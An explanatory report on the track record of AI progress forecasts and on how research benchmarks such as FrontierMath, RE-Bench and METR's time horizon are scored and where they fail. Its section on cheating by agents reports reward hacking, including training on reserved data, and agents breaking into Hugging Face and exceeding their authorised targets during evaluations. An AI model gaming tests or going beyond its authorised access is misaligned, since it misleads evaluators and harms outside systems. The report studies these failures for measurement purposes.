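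Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, answered 111 questions about AI progress in a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions averaged out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers in certain subfields. When they overestimated, they often did so by a wide margin, with the true value falling below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

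The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts took part from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the answers were known by mid-2025 for 38 of the 172 questions, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI. For three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had put the probability of AI reaching the scores it did at 21%, 25% and 44%. The superforecasters had put it at 9%, 7% and 20%.

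The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) and 0.60 million tonnes (experts), but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither the superforecasters nor the experts did better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

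### Forecasts a year ahead

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year. The 421 who took part were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 raised several of the starting values, and some people answered before it and others after.

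| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
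| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look almost perfect, though for FrontierMath this was partly luck. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before o3 was around 30% too low and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high, and the two errors largely cancelled. The starting value of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3, whereas Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured at most about 19%.

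Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so participants judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges did. The survey had supplied a revenue figure from August 2024, and by December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the old baseline explains only a small part of the error.

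Four more questions were about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Participants gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

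The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018. Its editors have graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. They attach no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and the 48% hit rate means little without knowing how bold the predictions were. The breakdown by topic is more useful. If a partial hit counts as half, predictions from the first seven years scored 75% on the AI industry's products and behaviour and 63% on research, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The editors attribute most misses to timing. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this happened later, by 2022.

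In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and superforecasters, forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

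Nearly all the growth that experts had expected over eight months appeared in 18 days. Some of this reflects METR's testing schedule, since a new model affects the indicator only once METR has measured it. But the forecasts were for the longest horizon achieved by any model, so a weaker model later in the year can't lower the figure. By May, the figure had already passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the experts' median.

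### Forecasts about mathematics

Forecasts about science are rarer, because discoveries are harder to specify than test scores. The best examples concern the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven mathematics problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one.

In August and September 2025, the panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of these problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also collected their reasons. Pessimists wrote that the problems required new concepts, that AI could only recombine known techniques, and that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years. Optimists cited the Olympiad results and a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company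 and a group of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the checks, and the proof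 passed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that, for the 2027 question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute declares it so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 cannot meet those conditions before September 2028, which is too late for a "yes" on the 2027 question. Mayland had noticed the rule and answered 2% for 2027, though he gave AI a better chance of succeeding by 2030 than most panellists did.

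The experts' 10% should therefore receive an excellent score of 0.01, even though AI reached the milestone more than a year before the deadline. If the question had asked about the date of a correct proof, the same 10% would have scored 0.81. The 2030 version could still resolve either way. The institute took more than seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved, and a similar delay would push recognition of these proofs into the 2030s. The question was meant to track what AI could do, but its outcome also depends on how long the institute takes to recognise a proof.

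Other versions of the question use different terms, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability ...* (October 2024) requires the AI system to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked whether the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved would be solved by AI, and forecasters gave this a 38% chance. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, set a deadline of July 2025. Forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and no AI system solved one by the deadline.

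The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and had still been in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many users don't update their old answers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though much later than 2026. Claude, when asked, put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. After the proof came out, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

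Some forecasts of AI mathematics have instead been too optimistic. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometry and analysis, giving itself at least a 50% chance of solving each one. Models of the same family then worked on them until 1 September. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a calibration study of this attempt, reports that 75 conjectures were still open at the end and that another eight turned out to have been settled before the main attempt began. The models therefore solved at most 17 of the other 92 conjectures, while the probabilities given in August implied at least 46.

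### AI companies on automated researchers

AI companies' boldest forecasts about their own products concern AI that does AI research. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on course to have an "intern-level" assistant for its research by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher in 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

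On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, according to its own measurements, it had met its first goal, a research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of labour for every working day of human labour, and their success rate on researchers' tasks had risen since January. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

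By that definition, the forecast came true on time. Human interns also work under direction and need correcting, so the interventions don't disqualify the system. But outsiders had no way to check this, because "intern-level" set no success rate and no limit on human help. OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result. The 3.1 figure doesn't solve this problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

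The goal for March 2028 will be harder to meet. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, which people at OpenAI still do. Altman spoke in 2025 of a fully automated researcher, but OpenAI wrote in 2026 of one that works "under human supervision". Anyone scoring this forecast should decide now which version they mean.

Other public predictions by prominent figures in AI have mostly come true late, if at all. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small site that tracks such predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal was correct. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The other three misses were predictions for 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any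 human, and Altman that agents would join the workforce. Five predictions selected for the attention they attracted cannot establish a general error rate, but all four misses expected progress too soon.

### Are forecasters reliably too slow?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, as with the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis, but not so consistently that readers should move every predicted date forward. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, people expected it to remain beyond AI's reach for years and thought that AI would not score above 5%, as a contributor of problems recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Scores reached 10 to 25% within months. The organisers then added a harder set, including problems they thought AI might not solve for decades. By May 2026, a Google system had solved 48% of that set, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

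Levermore tested the proposed correction on the 2016 survey by moving all the predicted dates closer. This would have improved the score if the surveyed researchers had consistently predicted milestones too late. Instead, dividing every predicted wait by 1.2 worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to about 0.26. Lengthening the waits worsened it at least as much. However, the test stops in early 2023, so it leaves out the years of fastest progress.

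Some later forecasts were also too fast. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and predicted more than three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found. Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very rapid progress, did well overall that year, but their worst results were overestimates. According to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen overestimated scores on RE-Bench. Across the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

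Whether forecasts are too early or too late seems to depend on the kind of question. Groups forecasting results on a fixed test several years ahead have usually underestimated progress, while people who announce a date by which AI will have transformed a profession have usually named one too early, partly because those who expect little change seldom announce a date. The main exception is company revenue, a real-world effect that even enthusiasts underestimated.

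The number of misses also overstates the evidence against the forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI outcomes that later happened. If the four were independent, those forecasts implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all would happen. But the same advance, language models that reason at length before answering, probably drove much of the progress on all four. If the outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, the implied chance was 2.3%, or about one in 43, which still reflects badly on the forecasts but much less so.

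The Metaculus forecasters and the tournament's participants both underestimated benchmark results during the years when language models improved rapidly. Their errors are closer to a single shared surprise than to two independent pieces of evidence that forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress. A forecaster who now doubles every estimate of AI progress assumes that the next few years will bring another surprise of the same kind.

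### How to word a milestone

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that the field has too few resolved forecasts to learn from. Some of those it has are of little use because they were poorly worded. The Olympiad question worked well because it had a date, problems that nobody had seen before and a known threshold for gold. Many other questions had flaws that their writers could have avoided.

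Levermore had to guess at what "feasible" meant, since the survey defined it as something a leading laboratory *could* do within a year if it chose to, and outsiders can observe only what laboratories have done and disclosed. A milestone should therefore be an observable event. As the Clay rule illustrates, it should also be an event that measures what the question is meant to measure. Asking when a proof would pass a public Lean check would have measured capability, while asking separately when the institute would recognize it would have measured how mathematicians receive such a proof. Both are worth knowing, but a single forecast that combines them doesn't clearly measure either.

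A forecasting question needs a starting value with a date and a named source. The people who forecast revenue in 2025 started from a figure that was four months old, and those who forecast FrontierMath started from a company's score, although the question would be resolved using another organisation's tests. The test also has to stay the same. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, so the earlier score of 24.5% and the later score of 72.6% are not from quite the same test. If a company controls the measure, as OpenAI does with its risk ratings, the question needs a fallback in case the company abandons the measure.

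Phrases such as "independently", "under human direction" and "substantially assist" need the most care, because they determine whether an event counts as automation or augmentation. The panel's organisers defined "substantially assist" by asking whether five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Even so, optimistic panellists interpreted the phrase more broadly than pessimistic ones. A count is easier to agree on. OpenAI could have defined its intern goal as a system that, by 30 September 2026, completes at least half of 50 research tasks without human intervention, with outside researchers choosing tasks that each take a skilled person two to five days. It would then have been clear whether OpenAI had met the goal.

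Forecasts of even a clear milestone can depend on how the question is framed. When researchers in the 2016 survey were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, they said within ten years. When asked how likely this was at ten years, they said 27.5%. Asking both questions at least exposes the inconsistency. Sarma and colleagues estimated that such framing shifts forecasts of human-level AI by ten to 15 years. The definition of the milestone matters even more. In one large survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

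### Predictable indicators and valid ones

Forecasters did best on benchmarks a year ahead, but that may not make benchmarks better indicators, because a score can be easy to forecast for reasons that have little to do with its validity. Developers work hard to raise SWE-bench scores, for example, which helps to make a steady rise predictable. Participants forecast the RE-Bench score within 3%, but its tasks are much tidier than real AI research, as Epoch AI points out, so the accuracy of the forecast does not show whether AI can do the research.

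An extreme case is the forecast that no AI system will become a Nobel laureate in 2027. The prize's rules make it almost certain to earn a perfect Brier score, however many of that year's discoveries AI makes. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone, even after a year of dramatic results in mathematics, as Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* That surprise shows a weakness in the forecasts, but it doesn't make solved problems a worse measure of discovery.

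Predictability is still useful for the more limited purpose of detecting acceleration. If an indicator has followed a steady trend, people can record in advance what they would expect without any new acceleration, then notice if the slope changes. The time-horizon forecasts of April 2026 proved useful in this way within three weeks, because the experts had specified a number for what they considered normal progress.

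## What do benchmark scores say about research ability?

Even when a benchmark score is predictable, how well it indicates research ability depends largely on the test's design. A benchmark has tasks, a scoring rule, and a setup that fixes the tools, time and computing power a system may use. The scoring rule matters most, because a benchmark can include only work that somebody knows how to score.

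### How research benchmarks are scored

The simplest way to score a benchmark is to compare each answer with a known one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, FrontierMath has 338 original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The 43 hardest make up Tier 4. The AI system can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that outputs its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, so a system can lose the point through a slip at the end of a good argument, or earn it with a bad argument that happens to reach the right value.

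*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule for theoretical physics. Its organisers asked specialists for 50 hard problems from current research, with answers that were easy to check, difficult to guess and not yet public. Contributors often adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem moves a published calculation about a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole, from five dimensions to four. The new calculation took an author of the original paper about a day. Most of the answers were formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so the organisers added numerical values to the questions and graded the resulting numbers.

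Other research problems have no single right answer, because a result can always be a little better. RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, handles this by rescaling each raw result *y*:

*s* = (*y* − *y*₀) / (*y*₁ − *y*₀)

Here *y*₀ is the result of the starting solution, which everyone receives, and *y*₁ is the result of a strong reference solution. The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. Suppose they are 40% and 60% accurate. AI had reached a score of 1.13 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, which in this example would correspond to 62.6% accuracy. The scale depends heavily on the starting solution. A system that reaches 45% scores 0.25, but it would score 0.63 if the starting solution were only 20% accurate.

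Replication benchmarks grade AI agents against published research. *ReplicationBench* (2025) divides astrophysics papers into tasks that cover each paper's setup, derivations, data analysis and code. Astrophysics suits this approach because much of it relies on archived data and computation, so an agent can redo the work without new observations. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems that involve reproducing a published derivation in theoretical physics and 43 that change one of the theoretical conditions and require a new analysis.

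For some kinds of work, expert opinion is the only available standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can recognise the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

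### Deriving the time horizon

Percentages, rescaled scores and rates of agreement are hard to compare. METR's time horizon instead measures what an agent can do by how many hours the same work takes a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, explains how to calculate it.

First, METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task, *t*, is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method, an attempt counted as a failure if the person quit, gave a wrong answer or was still working after eight hours, according to a review of the paper. Leaving out these failures makes hard tasks look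 shorter than they are. METR still thinks its times are probably too long overall, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day.

Next, an agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the task's length:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

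The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and METR fits *h* and *b* to the results. Each doubling of the task's length lowers this logarithm by *b*.

The curve then gives the horizons. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the left side of the equation is zero, so *t* = *h*, which makes *h* the 50% horizon. At 80%, the odds are four to one and the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is *h* / 2^(1.39/*b*).

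METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 and found an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Assuming exactly 16 hours gives a slope *b* of about 0.59, so the odds of success almost halve each time the task's length doubles. On the same curve, the 90% horizon is about 71 minutes and the 99% horizon about four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort it. But the calculation shows how much a headline figure depends on the chosen success rate.

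| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so small differences in the table mean little. The figure for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours until METR corrected an error in March 2026. Still, the time horizon has clearly grown. It doubled roughly every seven months until early 2025, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that it has since grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months.

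The measure is now close to its ceiling. When METR added the Mythos preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If an agent succeeds at nearly everything in the set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than the longest tasks, and METR can only extrapolate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that even the enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do.

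METR lists other limits. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster. It applies to software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Unlike most jobs, the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

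A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* found it strange that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to move together, had begun to diverge. In the formula, the ratio between them depends only on *b*, so a widening gap means that *b* has fallen and the curve is flatter. Task length is then a weaker predictor of which tasks an agent fails, and a measure based on length is less informative.

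### The case for benchmarks

Benchmark scores are the most timely indicator. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published the model's scores on about 40 tests, many alongside results for rival models. METR is slower, taking at least one or two weeks per model, and it skips some models entirely. But even a delay of months would be short compared with the decades that prizes take.

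Benchmarks also give every model the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons can also show that a model is stronger in one area than another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used an index that combines many tests and found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software, by 164 to 167.

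A benchmark score also reflects failures, so a score of 49 out of 50 shows that the model missed one problem. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders rarely learn how many others it tried and failed to solve.

Finally, benchmarks can show a large change in ability soon after it happens. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models left most of its research-level problems unsolved. Twenty months later, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, at an average cost of $2.33 each. The two sets of problems differ, but Chandra and colleagues judge their problems to be more advanced, on average, than those in earlier collections, so easier questions probably don't explain the improvement.

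### Saturation

Once the leading systems all score near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can't measure further progress. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the six models that OpenAI compared all scored between 92.6% and 96.0%.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 48% (May 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |
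| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup (September 2026) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from half solved to saturated in about four months. Its published scores use 41 private problems, so Astra's 97.6% means it missed one, and even a model with twice its ability could score at most 2.4 points higher. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that by 22 September Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before.

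Open-ended tasks saturate more slowly because a system can score above 1. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the eight machine-learning tasks in TasteVal so that the best achievable result far exceeds what experts reach. However, each task took about 30 hours to design and build.

### Faulty answer keys

Benchmark designers make mistakes too, and these matter more as scores rise. Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

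If a third of the Tier 4 problems were also faulty, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. The 48% from May would then have been about 72% of the attainable maximum, and a good part of the rise to 97.6% would have come from repairs to the test. Plotting both scores on one graph would therefore overstate the acceleration.

Similarly, Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but when they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected ones in every case. This is impressive, but checking started where Astra and the experts disagreed, so if both made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely than between independent experts.

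Software benchmarks have been no more reliable. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repairs, were flawed. Macey Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026) recounts that OpenAI stopped relying on that benchmark on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for details missing from the instructions, while others let incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of it.

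Physics benchmarks have the same problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Replication benchmarks are particularly prone to contamination because their answers are in published papers.

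OpenAI checked for contamination in ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a new version that used only flaws from the previous three months, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But the old scores overstated how well either model would do on new flaws.

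Keeping benchmark problems secret offers some protection against models training on them. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn have released none of their tasks. However, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, a conflict of interest that Epoch AI discloses. That access can't be the main reason for the high scores, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% on Tier 4 without it.

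It is also hard to separate recall from reasoning. Chandra and colleagues ran every agent a second time without internet access, and Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 of the 50 problems. Many of these depend on formulas from specialised papers that the agents could no longer look up, so the models must have memorised much of the physics literature. Such recall is useful for research, and human experts rely on it too, but it means a high score is only partly evidence of reasoning. One way to avoid this problem is to use questions that nobody has answered, such as the 68 open Erdős problems in the test Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

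### The test setup

EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. According to R&D World, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to real use, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what Astra can do, but the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies. Because the same model scores so differently under the two setups, a trend line that switches between them would be meaningless.

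The wording of an instruction can matter as much. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6% with a more aggressive one, but its acceptance of sound proposals fell from 100% to 74.4%.

Companies choose the settings for the scores they publish, and they sometimes revise the results. On Astra's launch day, OpenAI lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and changed four other figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found the changes by comparing archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users.

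Even with a fixed setup, whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the metric. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same runs in two ways. The first compared how good a model's final result was with the best human attempt. By this measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no sign of a change in pace. The second measured how much less computing time a model needed than the expert to reach the same result. This doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards.

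The two findings are compatible. Progress on such tasks usually slows over time, so a slightly better result can take many more hours of work. But a forecaster who saw only the second measure would report a dramatic change in slope that the first measure doesn't show.

### Cheating by agents

An agent can also get a high score by breaking the rules, which researchers call reward hacking. In TasteVal, an AI auditor examined each run, and people confirmed every violation it flagged. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the newest models, including Astra and Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful prompts and task design. METR also has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon.

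Cheating varies greatly between models, so benchmark results need to be checked for it. Otherwise, a drop in cheating could look like a drop in ability. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded the following month that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI then built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

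### From passing a test to useful work

A model that passes a sound test without cheating may still not have done useful work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a change. Automatic tests then check that the change fixes the problem and that everything else still works.

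For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so even good work often fails a second review. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

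After the adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with the automatic tests. The reviewers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes only had poor style, but others broke the program elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem. The gap appeared to grow by 9.6 points a year, though METR considers this weak evidence because the growth was not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at their release.

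The models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after criticism, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the finding that half of passing changes would be rejected may not hold for current models. But newer models still show a gap between benchmark scores and performance on other real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

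One reason may be that benchmarks provide an unusually clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by withholding the scoring rule from the model on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the best human experts to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the experts knew the rule. A drop is still what one would expect, since researchers often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

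### Which steps of research the scores cover

Models do much better at calculation than at judgement. Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems. On TASTE, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people, and most models were close to chance. The gap also appears within a single strong model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but near chance on TASTE.

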